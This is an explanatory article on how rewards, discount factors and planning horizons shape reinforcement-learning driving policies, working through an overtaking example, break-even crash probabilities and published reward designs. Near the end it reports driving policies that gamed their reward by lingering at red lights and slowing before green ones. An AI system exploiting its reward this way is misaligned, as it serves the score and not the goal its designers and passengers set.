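# Short-Sighted Rewards and Discounting in Autonomous Driving Policies

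## What do reward, discounting and planning horizon mean for a driving policy?

Reinforcement learning methods train a decision rule by trial and error. Software tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts the rule to increase the total score. In autonomous driving, the rule is called a policy. It is usually a neural network that maps what the vehicle observes to an action or a planned path. What a policy learns depends on the reward, which scores each moment of driving, and on the discount factor and planning horizon, which set how much later moments count relative to the present one. If later moments count for too little, the policy is short-sighted, or myopic, and may gain speed now but create danger a few seconds later.

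A car is on a motorway, 40 metres behind a lorry. The lorry is doing 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and the passengers in the car would like to do 30 (108 km/h). The car can stay where it is, close the gap, or pull out and pass. With a speed difference of 5 metres per second, passing takes about 20 seconds, from 40 metres behind the lorry to 40 metres in front.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

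The state is everything that affects what happens next, including speeds, gaps, lanes and a van coming up fast from behind. A real car observes only part of it. At each time step the policy outputs an action, which may be a steering angle and a throttle setting, or something coarser such as "change to the left lane". The state then advances by one step and the car receives a reward. Suppose steps last one second and the reward is the car's speed as a fraction of the desired speed, with −100 for a collision. The car then receives 0.83 per step behind the lorry and 1 per step on an open road.

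Training maximises the sum of rewards over the drive, called the return. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, give the standard discounted form:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

R is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so all rewards count equally when γ = 1 and only the next one counts when γ = 0.

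The value function gives the expected return from a state if the car follows a particular policy from then on. With γ = 0.99, staying behind the lorry forever has a value of about 83 (0.83 + 0.99 × 0.83 + …), and an open road has a value of 100. Getting past the lorry is therefore worth about 17, before allowing for the delay and risk of overtaking. The related action-value function gives the expected return for taking a particular action first and then following the policy. Many trained systems decide by comparing its values for "stay" and "pull out".

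### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

If every step paid a reward of 1, the return would be S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying by γ and subtracting leaves S − γS = 1, so S = 1/(1 − γ). A discounted stream is therefore worth as much as 1/(1 − γ) steps counted in full with nothing after them. Multiplying by the length of a time step turns this into seconds:

effective horizon = time step / (1 − γ)

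*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes OpenAI's video-game system, uses this formula. With steps of 0.133 seconds and a γ of 0.9993, the system had a horizon of about three minutes.

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives that, if average rewards stay steady over time, the share of the total weight more than h steps ahead is γ^h. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the effective horizon is 10 seconds, but 37% of the weight lies beyond it and 5% lies beyond 30 seconds.

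The planning horizon in seconds therefore depends on both γ and the time step. A γ of 0.7 with one decision per second gives a horizon of about 3.3 seconds. A γ of 0.99 gives 10 seconds if the steps last 0.1 seconds, and 100 seconds if they last one second. In the lorry example, a reward that arrives 20 seconds from now, when the car has finished passing, keeps less than 0.1% of its weight under the first setting, 13% under the second and 82% under the third.

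Published driving systems vary about as much. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected the settings of ten papers, partly by writing to their authors. The horizons in the table are calculated from those settings. CARLA is a widely used open driving simulator.

| Driving task | Time step | γ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA, building on imitation of human drivers | 0.1 s | 0.9 | 1 s |
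| Car-racing video game | 0.033 s | 0.99 | 3.3 s |
| City driving in CARLA (two papers; the settings of one are likely values) | 0.1 s | 0.99 | 10 s |
| Intersections with blocked views | 0.2 s, though some actions span several steps | 0.99 | 20 s |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 0.4 s | 0.99 | 40 s |
| High-level manoeuvres in CARLA | about 1 s | 0.99 | about 100 s |
| Driving with lane-change decisions and no fixed end | 2 s | 0.99 | 200 s |
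| Driving through a crowd of pedestrians | 0.1 s | 1 | no discounting |

The tenth paper also used 0.99, but even its first author did not know how long a step lasted in simulated time. So the same γ corresponds to horizons that differ by a factor of sixty. The value seems to be chosen more from habit than for reasons specific to driving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) also used 0.99 in two different simulators, the same value as in the standard Atari settings it started from.

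When the time step changes, γ should change too. To keep the same weight on a reward at a given clock time, the new γ must equal the old one raised to the power of the new step divided by the old step. A γ of 0.99 at 0.1 seconds therefore becomes 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, at one second. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026) uses a simpler rule for an engine, fixing the horizon in physical time and setting γ to 1 minus the step divided by that horizon. In the driving example, the horizon is 10 seconds, so this rule gives 0.9 at one second. The two rules nearly agree as long as the step is short compared with the horizon. If an engineer increases a car's decision rate from one per second to ten without changing γ, its planning horizon in seconds shrinks to a tenth of what it was.

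### Four sources of myopia

A low γ is the obvious source of short-sightedness, but raising γ does not change behaviour in a single direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork in which one branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. For a car behind a lorry, the first branch could stand for staying in lane and the second for darting into a gap that soon closes. The second branch returns 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Policies trained at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 would therefore both stay in lane, the first because it discounts the 50 too heavily and the second because the −50 cancels too much of the 50. Good behaviour in one test is thus weak evidence that a policy's horizon is long enough.

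A driving policy can also be short-sighted because its plans or training episodes end early. A planner that scores four-second paths ignores the fifth second, whatever γ is, unless the score includes an estimate of what happens later. Training episodes are often short too. Those in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) last up to 20 seconds, roughly the time it takes to pass the lorry. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that an objective that ends at a time limit can teach a policy to take more risks as the limit approaches.

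One of their test problems is close to the motorway scene. A car sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and earns a single reward of 1 for reaching it. Staying in the queue advances the car one place with a probability of 50%. Overtaking advances it with a probability of 80%, but carries a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. With unlimited time, staying in the queue always gets the car to the exit, whereas overtaking at every place would succeed only about 35% of the time (taking the remaining 10% to mean that the car stays put). With only one step left and one place to go, overtaking is the better choice, because it succeeds 80% of the time and staying in the queue only 50%, even though the risk of a collision is still 10%.

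If the reward increases with speed and includes no penalty for a short gap, the policy loses no reward by closing from 40 metres to 10 until the car hits something. In principle a collision penalty can discourage this, because the expected return averages over possible outcomes, including crashes. But the penalty has to be large enough, and crashes have to occur often enough in training, for the average to reflect them. If the reward depends only on speed, raising γ just makes the policy pursue speed over a longer horizon.

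Finally, a system may make a greedy choice, taking whichever action has the best immediate reward. This is what training at γ = 0 amounts to, but a controller that simply never looks past the next step has the same defect. Behind the lorry it leads to an odd mixture. Accelerating into the gap pays at once, so the car closes up. Pulling out pays no more at this step than staying in lane, so nothing starts the manoeuvre that would get the car past. (Many papers also use "greedy" for choosing the action with the highest estimated return. That is not myopic if the estimate covers enough of the future.)

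### Carrying value past the end of a plan

A policy that plans only a few steps ahead can still account for later rewards through bootstrapping, which uses a learned estimate of future return in place of rewards not yet observed. In the simplest version, the training target for an action is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. The same idea works at the end of a plan or an episode, where the estimated return is the sum of the discounted rewards up to the last step plus the estimated value of the last state, discounted by the number of steps taken to reach it.

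Suppose the car plans four seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, with γ = 0.99. The rewards within the plan carry only a third of the total discount weight, and the value of the final state has to account for the rest. Two plans may cover the same distance in those four seconds, but one ends 10 metres behind the lorry at 30 metres per second and the other ends in a clear lane beside it. The rewards within the plan cannot separate the two, so the choice between them depends on the value of the final state.

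So whether a time limit makes a policy myopic depends on how the training code treats the last state. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for such training, separates termination, after which no more reward is possible, from truncation, where the episode could have continued but the time ran out. A collision with the lorry is a termination, while the end of a 20-second simulation is a truncation, where the algorithm should bootstrap. If the algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending, a car that is closing fast on the lorry in the last second gets its speed reward but no penalty for any collision that would have followed.

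Bootstrapping at the time limit can help a lot. Pardo and colleagues used it to train a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, under two seconds of simulated time, and the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. But hopping is repetitive, so two seconds of it contain most of what there is to learn. A value estimate can only reflect consequences that occurred in the training data. If driving close behind lorries never led to a crash there, the estimated value of the final state will be too high, and bootstrapping will carry that error into the plan.

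### Part of the goal, or an aid to learning

γ can express how much future rewards matter. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical work on ideal agents, notes that discounting by γ is appropriate when γ is the probability of surviving each step, because a reward that may never come is worth less. But the usual values of γ make little sense as survival probabilities for driving. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a γ of 0.99 would mean that a drive has a 1% chance of ending at each step and lasts ten seconds on average. For drives that last an hour on average, γ would have to be about 0.99997.

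The better explanation is that γ helps the algorithm learn. Distant rewards depend on many things the car does not control, so returns that include them vary widely between attempts. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes discounting as a common way to reduce this variance; it biases the objective but often improves convergence. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that for several algorithms, reducing γ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting noise in limited data. The benefit depended strongly on the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found, on a task unrelated to driving, that larger discount factors made it easier to plan far ahead but made learning less stable.

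Knox and colleagues separate the two roles. They hold that a drive with an end should be judged by its undiscounted return, although nearly all the papers they surveyed discount in training. This seems right for a trip to a destination. A crash in the fortieth minute is no less bad for the passengers than one in the first, and the rewards of a finite drive have a finite sum even without discounting. Their position does not apply to a task with no end, such as the lane-change problem in the table, where an undiscounted sum could grow without limit.

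If γ is only an aid, its value should depend on what the learner can handle, and designers can raise it as training proceeds. OpenAI did this with its game-playing system. When it resumed training an already skilled agent with a longer horizon, the agent's win rate improved, up to the longest horizons tried (6 to 12 minutes). This result comes from one game with plentiful simulated experience, so it does not show whether longer horizons would also help a driving policy.

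### Horizons that are too short or too long

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper on reinforcement learning, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue that neither a long nor a short horizon is good in itself. They distinguish reacting to nearby objects, manoeuvring within the line of sight (such as merging and passing), and planning a whole route, each of which needs a longer horizon than the one before. They suggest that with too short a horizon, a car may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which wears out the brakes and forces other drivers to react defensively. The arithmetic supports this. A car travelling at 14 metres per second needs about seven seconds to brake gently to a halt, but with a horizon of one second (γ = 0.9 with a time step of 0.1 seconds), a penalty seven seconds away keeps less than a thousandth of its weight.

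Their opposite case is a car with too long a horizon, which learns to drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for congested intersections miles ahead. Other drivers lose patience, and accidents may follow. Both cases are thought experiments, and the fuel-saving one can also be read as showing a flaw in the reward that a shorter horizon would have hidden. If the reward gave proper weight to the passengers' time and to the danger of obstructing traffic, looking further ahead would not by itself make driving so slowly worthwhile. A long horizon also makes the car's present behaviour depend on guesses about traffic miles away, and a better reward would not make those guesses more reliable.

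## How does discounting make a later crash count for less?

A risky manoeuvre usually brings its reward before any penalty. When the car pulls out from behind the lorry, it gains speed immediately, but a collision with the van coming up from behind would happen some seconds later. Discounting reduces both the reward for speed and the penalty for crashing, but it reduces the penalty more because the crash comes later. How much risk a policy accepts for speed therefore depends on γ.

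### The break-even crash probability

Let g be the extra reward from overtaking when all goes well, discounted and added up. With probability p, overtaking leads to a crash k steps later. The car then pays a penalty C and also loses the rewards it would have collected from that step on, which are worth F at that moment. Both losses lie k steps ahead, so at the moment of decision they count for γ^k of their size. On average, overtaking beats staying behind when

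g > γ^k × p × (C + F)

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

p* = g / (γ^k × (C + F))

Below p*, overtaking has the higher expected return, so a policy that maximises return will overtake. If the drive has no fixed end and the reward is r per step, F is r/(1 − γ), by the same sum used for the effective horizon.

This example uses invented numbers and one-second steps. Overtaking earns a reward of 1.0 per second instead of 0.8 for five seconds. After that, both choices earn 1 per second, unless the overtaking car crashes at second 5, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the drive.

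| Step in the calculation | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted gain: 0.2 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) | 0.555 | 0.980 |
| Weight of a crash at second 5: γ⁵ | 0.168 | 0.951 |
| Future reward lost: 1/(1 − γ) | 3.3 | 100 |
| Penalty plus lost reward | 103.3 | 200 |
| The same, times the weight | 17.4 | 190.2 |
| Break-even probability: gain divided by the line above | 3.2% | 0.5% |

At γ = 0.7, the policy overtakes even if one attempt in 31 ends in a crash. At γ = 0.99, it no longer overtakes if the crash risk is above about one in 194. Without discounting, and with 20 minutes of driving left, the gain would be 1 and the loss 1,300, so the limit would be one in 1,300. If an undiscounted return is the right measure of a finite drive, the policy allows nearly seven times too much risk here even at γ = 0.99, and a car that meets many lorries takes that risk many times.

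Knox and colleagues test driving rewards with a similar comparison. They calculate the crash risk at which taking a trip scores no better under a reward function than leaving the car parked. Their calculation doesn't include discounting, so a reward function could pass their test and still produce a reckless policy if training discounts heavily.

### The penalty and the lost future

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.7 cuts the weight of the crash by a factor of 5.7, because the loss is five seconds away. It also cuts the future reward at stake from 100 to 3.3, which nearly halves the total loss. The gain from overtaking shrinks by a factor of 1.8, which partly offsets these reductions. Together, the three changes make the break-even probability about six times higher.

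The future reward lost in a crash acts as an implicit penalty. If the explicit penalty of 100 is removed from the example, the break-even probability at γ = 0.99 only doubles, to 1.0%. At γ = 0.7 it rises to 99%, because five seconds at a slightly higher speed are then worth almost as much as all the discounted reward that follows.

Jaeger and colleagues rely on this implicit penalty. Their car earns one point for each percent of the route it completes, and a collision ends the episode with an extra penalty of only 1. They keep the extra penalty small so that a car that cannot yet drive does not lose reward for setting off. On one of their 1 km training routes, a car doing 10 metres per second earns 0.1 points per step of 0.1 seconds. A crash halfway forfeits 50 points, but discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces this to about 10. A crash ten metres before the end forfeits only 1 point. With the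 extra penalty included, the same collision reduces the car's return by about 11 points in the middle of the route and 2 near the end, although it is equally bad for the people involved.

The implicit penalty for crashing also depends on the sign of the reward. If the car loses 0.1 per step on the road and earns nothing until it arrives, ending the episode early can increase its return. When arrival is so far off that its discounted reward is negligible, a crash at γ = 0.99 spares the car discounted losses of 10, so an explicit crash penalty must exceed 10 before crashing lowers the return. *ROSARL* (2023), a theoretical work on safety through rewards alone, includes a similar case, in which too small a penalty makes it optimal to enter an unsafe state to avoid further losses elsewhere.

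### Why a larger crash penalty is not enough

The designer could keep γ = 0.7 and raise the crash penalty, but any given penalty cancels the discount only for a crash at one particular time. In the example, raising the penalty from 100 to 637 brings the break-even probability back to 0.5% for a crash at second 5. To cancel the discount on a loss k steps away, the designer has to multiply that loss by γ^(−k), which is different for every k. The next table keeps the gain from overtaking fixed and varies the time of the crash.

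| Time of crash | Correction γ^(−k) at γ = 0.7 | Break-even: γ = 0.99, penalty 100 | Break-even: γ = 0.7, penalty 100 | Break-even: γ = 0.7, penalty 637 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2.0 | 0.50% | 1.1% | 0.18% |
| 5 s | 5.9 | 0.52% | 3.2% | 0.52% |
| 10 s | 35 | 0.54% | 19% | 3.1% |
| 20 s | 1,253 | 0.60% | accepts a certain crash | accepts a certain crash |

With the larger penalty, the short-sighted policy is nearly three times too cautious about a crash two seconds away and almost six times too bold about one ten seconds away, compared with the policy at γ = 0.99. It would still overtake even if a crash 20 seconds away were certain.

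Adjusting the penalty for each crash cannot fully correct for discounting, because the same crash follows several decisions with different delays. It may come 20 seconds after the decision to pull out, 5 seconds after the decision to carry on and half a second after the last steering movement. The penalty is applied once, but discounting reduces it by a different amount for each decision.

There is a setting in which one penalty does suffice. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider states from which a crash has become unavoidable, such as a car too close to a pedestrian to stop. They assume that the crash always follows within H steps, and that an action's result is never random. If the penalty C applies at every step from the crash onwards, the best policy avoids all such states when

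C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. The formula corrects for the longest possible delay, and shorter delays then get more deterrence than they need. The bound H is plausible for the pedestrian, because a car can brake to a standstill within a known time. It is less helpful for overtaking, which makes a crash more likely without making it certain. To deter a manoeuvre with a 1% chance of a crash, the total loss has to be a hundred times larger than for one that always ends in a crash.

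Knox and colleagues describe how, when the collision penalty is very large, a policy that still drives badly can correctly learn that it is too dangerous for it to drive, and then get stuck in the habit of not moving. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the collision weight gradually to its true value during training. *ROSARL* derives the smallest penalty that minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state, and finds that it depends on the size of the task and on how well the agent can control where it ends up. A penalty tuned on short, quiet routes may therefore be wrong for long or crowded ones. Moving crashes out of the reward and into a separate safety limit does not help by itself if the limit discounts them in the same way.

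### γ as a chance of survival

Treating γ as the chance of surviving each step helps explain why a short-sighted policy is careless. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) set out the argument in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. If a drive faces a constant hazard λ, the chance that it is still under way after t steps is e^(−λt). A reward at step t is worth its size times that chance, which is the same as discounting with γ = e^(−λ).

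At γ = 0.7 per second, the policy is optimal for a world in which the drive has a 30% chance of ending each second. A crash at second 5 matters only in the 17% of cases where the drive lasts that long.

The hazard implied by γ is the same whatever the car does, but the risk of a real crash depends on the gap the car leaves and on whether it pulls out, which are the choices the policy has to learn. Ending an episode at a collision already includes that risk in the expected return. Discounting adds a second, fictitious risk that the episode will end, without the penalty that a real crash carries.

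Fedus and colleagues suggest that discounting can prepare a policy for risks it did not encounter in training. In overtaking, however, discounting makes the car hurry, which is the opposite of what a safety engineer would want. It has the same effect as a risk that the drive will end at any second for reasons beyond the car's control, so the best response is to collect speed rewards while they last.

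The survival reading also assumes that the hazard is known. If the hazard is uncertain, each second of survival is evidence that it is low, so distant rewards should lose weight more slowly. Fedus and colleagues reproduce a result by Sozou that, for one simple distribution of possible hazards with mean κ, a reward after time t has weight 1/(1 + κt), which is called hyperbolic discounting. With the same average hazard as γ = 0.7, a crash at second 5 would keep 36% of its weight instead of 17%, and one at second 20 would keep 12% instead of 0.08%.

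Late crashes would then count for far more, but the policy could become inconsistent. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that preferences may change over time under non-exponential discounting. A car might rate a gap in traffic as not worth the risk while it is still far off, then pull out when it arrives, because the gain is now immediate and any crash is still seconds away. Discounting with a fixed γ avoids such reversals.

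### What the learning update does with a collision

The calculations so far assume that a crash ends the drive, but a policy learns this only if the training code marks a collision as a terminal state. The code then does not bootstrap from the next state, so the policy loses all the discounted reward it would have earned by driving on. If the code instead continues the episode after a collision, the policy loses only the rewards it misses before it drives again.

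The time a car takes to recover from a crash can matter as much as γ. Suppose the crash penalty in the overtaking example is 1 instead of 100, with γ = 0.99. If the crash is terminal, the break-even crash probability is 1.0%. If the car is driving again after two seconds, it rises to 34%, and if recovery is instant, the policy overtakes even when a crash is certain. With a terminal crash and γ reduced to 0.7, the break-even probability is 76%.

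In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) compared these treatments on a one-tenth-scale racing car that learns without human help. One policy drives the car, and after a collision a fixed controller backs it away from the wall and returns control to the policy. The reward at each step is the car's speed, and the penalty for a collision is ten times the speed at impact. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds and γ is 0.99, so the effective horizon is five seconds.

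The terminal version ignores everything that happens after a collision. The authors call this a hidden collision penalty because the reward function does not contain it. The time-out version bootstraps from the state after recovery as if the car had got there in one step. ReBound also bootstraps from that state, but discounts its value by γ^L, where L is the number of steps until the policy drives again.

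At a constant speed, the explicit crash penalty equals the reward from ten steps of driving, or half a second. In the time-out version, this is the only loss from a crash, which the authors give as the reason it drove too aggressively. ReBound adds the reward lost during recovery, which took 38 steps on average on one course, for a total loss of about 42 steps' reward after discounting. The terminal version adds all discounted future reward, for a total of 110 steps' reward.

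Honda and colleagues tested the trained policies in simulation on three courses, running each version 50 times per course. A run ended after 25 seconds or at the first collision.

| Course | Terminal: return, runs with a crash | Time-out: return, runs with a crash | ReBound: return, runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabTrack-Sim (small indoor track) | 52.9, 70% | 11.1, 100% | 139.7, 3% |
| MoscowRaceway (scaled-down circuit) | 136.3, 87% | 84.5, 100% | 234.8, 30% |
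| Oschersleben (scaled-down circuit) | 161.9, 73% | 52.7, 100% | 220.7, 33% |

The poor result of the time-out version fits the arithmetic. The terminal version's result is more surprising, since it penalizes a crash most heavily and still crashed far more often than ReBound. The paper's explanation is that the terminal version's target falls almost to zero just before a collision, and the network smooths out this sudden drop, so the large penalty does not deter the policy. ReBound's target drops by only about a third, which is easier to learn.

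However, the comparison changes two things at once, because ReBound also uses reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward to keep the learned values small. Without centering, the new target earned slightly less than the terminal version on the first two courses and about half as much on Oschersleben, and it crashed in 97% and 93% of runs on the two circuits. The correction for recovery time was therefore not enough by itself. Centering alone did not produce fast driving either. The table does not show how much of the improvement came from the correction.

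The results also depended on the algorithm. All three versions in the table use TD-MPC2, which plans a few steps ahead with a learned model. When the authors tried the ReBound update in SAC, another common algorithm, the return rose on two courses but fell on Oschersleben, from 256.5 for the terminal version to 186.8. The terminal version's return there was higher than that of any version in the table. On the real car, in runs that ended at the first collision, ReBound averaged 2.0 metres per second and the terminal version 1.2, but the authors trained each version only once.

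In a further test, Honda and colleagues varied the recovery time in recorded data and retrained small networks on the altered data. With a recovery of 640 steps, or 32 seconds, discounting should leave about 0.2% of the value that follows. The ReBound network's estimate for the crash still included 31% of that value, which made slow recoveries look much less harmful than they were. This raises a concern about serious crashes.

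Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, made the opposite choice for indoor robots. They let a robot continue after a collision to gather more experience near difficult obstacles, but still marked every collision as terminal in the update. They argue that otherwise rewards earned after the collision would partly offset the penalty, and the policy would learn from continuing after a collision, which can't happen in the test because any collision is a failure. Allowing two collisions per episode instead of one raised the success rate in an unfamiliar environment from 74% to 80%.

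Treating a collision as terminal is more realistic for cars on public roads. ReBound assumes that the car can recover from every collision and leaves irrecoverable failures to future work. That assumption suits a toy car that loses two seconds when it touches a duct hose, but not a car that hits a lorry on the motorway and cannot continue its trip. If a simulator lets traffic continue after an impact, the policy can still learn that the trip resumes after a crash, unless the update treats the impact as the end.

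## How do rewards for progress lead to unsafe driving?

A driving reward has to include a term for progress, because otherwise a policy could avoid crashes by staying parked. The size of this term relative to the collision penalty determines how much risk is worth taking to arrive sooner. If the progress term is too large, a policy can drive unsafely even when it has a long horizon and collisions end the episode.

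### The usual weighted sum

Most published rewards add up several terms, each multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses:

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collision − w₃ × discomfort − w₄ × rule-breaking

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts driving rewards into these four groups. The simplest collision term is a fixed penalty, which is the same for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers therefore increase the penalty with the square of the speed, and others add a penalty for near misses. Comfort terms mostly penalise strong acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or sharp steering, though nine of the reviewed papers have no comfort term. Rule terms typically cover staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit.

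Some designers give the car a single reward for progress when it arrives. Many prefer to reward it at every step for things like distance covered, speed, or closeness to a target speed. Others give it a small penalty at every step until it arrives. All of these choices can have unintended effects. A reward for speed also rewards a car that is going the wrong way, and a target speed usually equals the speed limit, so the car loses reward when it slows down for fog or dense traffic. A penalty for hard braking, which two of the papers use, discourages emergency stops that would prevent a collision.

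Progress and safety conflict most sharply when the car ought to stand still. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle, where the penalty for waiting can grow larger than the penalty for driving into it. The roundabout reward in the survey by Knox and colleagues subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane permanently, the penalty for waiting matches the penalty for hitting it after ten seconds, or after about eleven seconds with the discount factor used in training.

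The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA is even more lopsided. It adds 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage. If damage ranges from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues assume, the damage from wrecking the car cancels the reward for only 0.02 millimetres of progress. A collision also ends the episode, and leaving the lane subtracts up to 2 points.

### A crash halfway or a parked car

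Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 pre-2021 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and proposed eight checks for a reward function. The checks cover hints about how to drive, disagreement with people about which of two drives is better, too much tolerance of risk, loopholes, missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete published descriptions.

To test whether a reward matches people's preferences, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car. Nine of the ten papers they studied most closely allowed the comparison; in the tenth, a collision seems to be impossible. The returns below are undiscounted.

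| Driving task | Stays parked | Crashes halfway | Completes the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections with blocked views | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd of pedestrians | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| City driving in the original CARLA paper | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City driving in CARLA, building on imitation | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| City driving in CARLA, with a target speed | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
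| High-level manoeuvres in CARLA | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Motorway driving with overtaking | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Car-racing video game | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −515.71. The value in the table follows from its formula and agrees with its final result.)

Seven of the nine rewards score the crash higher than the parked car. One of the seven is for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues do not hold to real-world standards. The exact values depend on their assumptions, such as a 1 km route where a paper gave no length, but most of the gaps are too wide for other assumptions to change which scores higher.

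All nine rewards score a completed drive highest, so the result does not mean that a trained policy would crash on purpose. But in six of the seven failures, a crash halfway still earns almost half as much as a completed drive, so nearly all of the deterrent is the implicit penalty of lost future reward. In the city-driving reward with a target speed, the explicit penalty for a crash is 1 point, which a car at the right speed earns in a tenth of a second. A policy can still learn from such a reward to avoid crashes when it can do so without giving up other reward, but the reward is a poor guide when the safe choice is to wait or to stay at home.

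### How much crash risk a reward allows

The two rewards that pass this test can still allow too much risk. To measure it, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If p is the share of drives that succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, then

return when parked = p × return of a completed drive + (1 − p) × return of a crash

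The intersection reward makes a simple example. It subtracts 0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash after 2 seconds gives −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, and waiting until the time limit of 20 seconds gives −1. Solving for p:

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

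Crossing therefore scores better than waiting as long as the chance of a crash is below 16.5%, or about one in six. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so that threshold is equivalent to one collision every 110 metres.

The reward for driving through a crowd is the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of one collision per 1.02 km. That is still about 2,000 times the crash rate Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Their estimate is rough and includes only collisions reported to the police, so the true gap is probably smaller, but unreported scrapes are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

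### What discounting changes

These calculations leave out discounting, which can move the indifference point in either direction. The next table applies the intersection paper's γ of 0.99 at every step.

| Outcome at the intersection | Undiscounted return | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses in 4 seconds | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Crashes after 2 seconds | −10.10 | −9.23 |
| Waits for 20 seconds | −1.00 | −0.63 |
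| Highest crash risk at which crossing pays | 16.5% | 12.9% |

Here discounting makes the policy more cautious. The crash comes after two seconds, so its penalty keeps most of its weight, while the penalty for waiting builds up over 20 seconds and loses more than a third. The effect grows with the time limit. With the paper's 60-second limit for when other cars are hidden from view, the acceptable crash risk is 35% without discounting and 16% with it.

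On a longer drive, discounting can have the opposite effect, as in the overtaking example. In the city-driving system that builds on imitation, the reward at each 0.1-second step is the speed in km/h, and γ is 0.9. At 60 km/h, a car that crashes after 30 seconds has collected 18,000 points. If the designer raises the total crash penalty to 20,000, this drive scores −2,000 and the reward passes the undiscounted test. But at γ = 0.9, when the car sets off, the speed reward is worth about 600 points and the penalty 30 seconds later less than a billionth of a point, so setting off still has the higher return even though the crash is certain. The policy might brake once the crash is a second away, when the penalty has 35% of its full weight, but by then it may be too late to stop.

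A reward should therefore pass the test twice, once without discounting to check the goal and once with the training γ to check what the policy will learn.

### Rewards for a way of driving

Many rewards also include terms for how the car drives, a kind of reward shaping that Knox and colleagues found in 13 of the 19 papers. The terms reward staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or passing other vehicles, and one penalises lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. These habits are usually part of good driving, but a policy that maximises the reward will keep to them even when they are harmful. In the racing game, the reward for staying near the centre of the track kept the car from taking the fastest line through bends, as the designers pointed out.

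Shaping can leave the best policy unchanged. In the best-known safe method, the designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. If Φ is zero after the episode ends, the discounted sum of these terms over a drive is −Φ(first state), which is the same for every policy. Suppose Φ is the number of metres driven and γ = 1. A car that crashes after 500 metres gains 500 points on the way and loses them all at the crash. The shaping guides the policy towards the destination without making a drive that ends in a crash worth more than staying parked.

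Knox and colleagues recommend methods with such guarantees. Eight of the papers they studied more closely used shaped rewards, but none of those eight discussed such a method. All eight research teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. Tuning the reward this way can fit it to one algorithm and one length of training, and the effects of changing either are unknown.

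Jaeger and colleagues found a more recent example when they retrained Roach, a widely used policy for CARLA. Roach's reward compares the car's speed, position and heading with values computed by hand-written rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and collect more reward during the next red phase. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but it still slowed down as it approached a green light, presumably because this made the light more likely to be red when it arrived.

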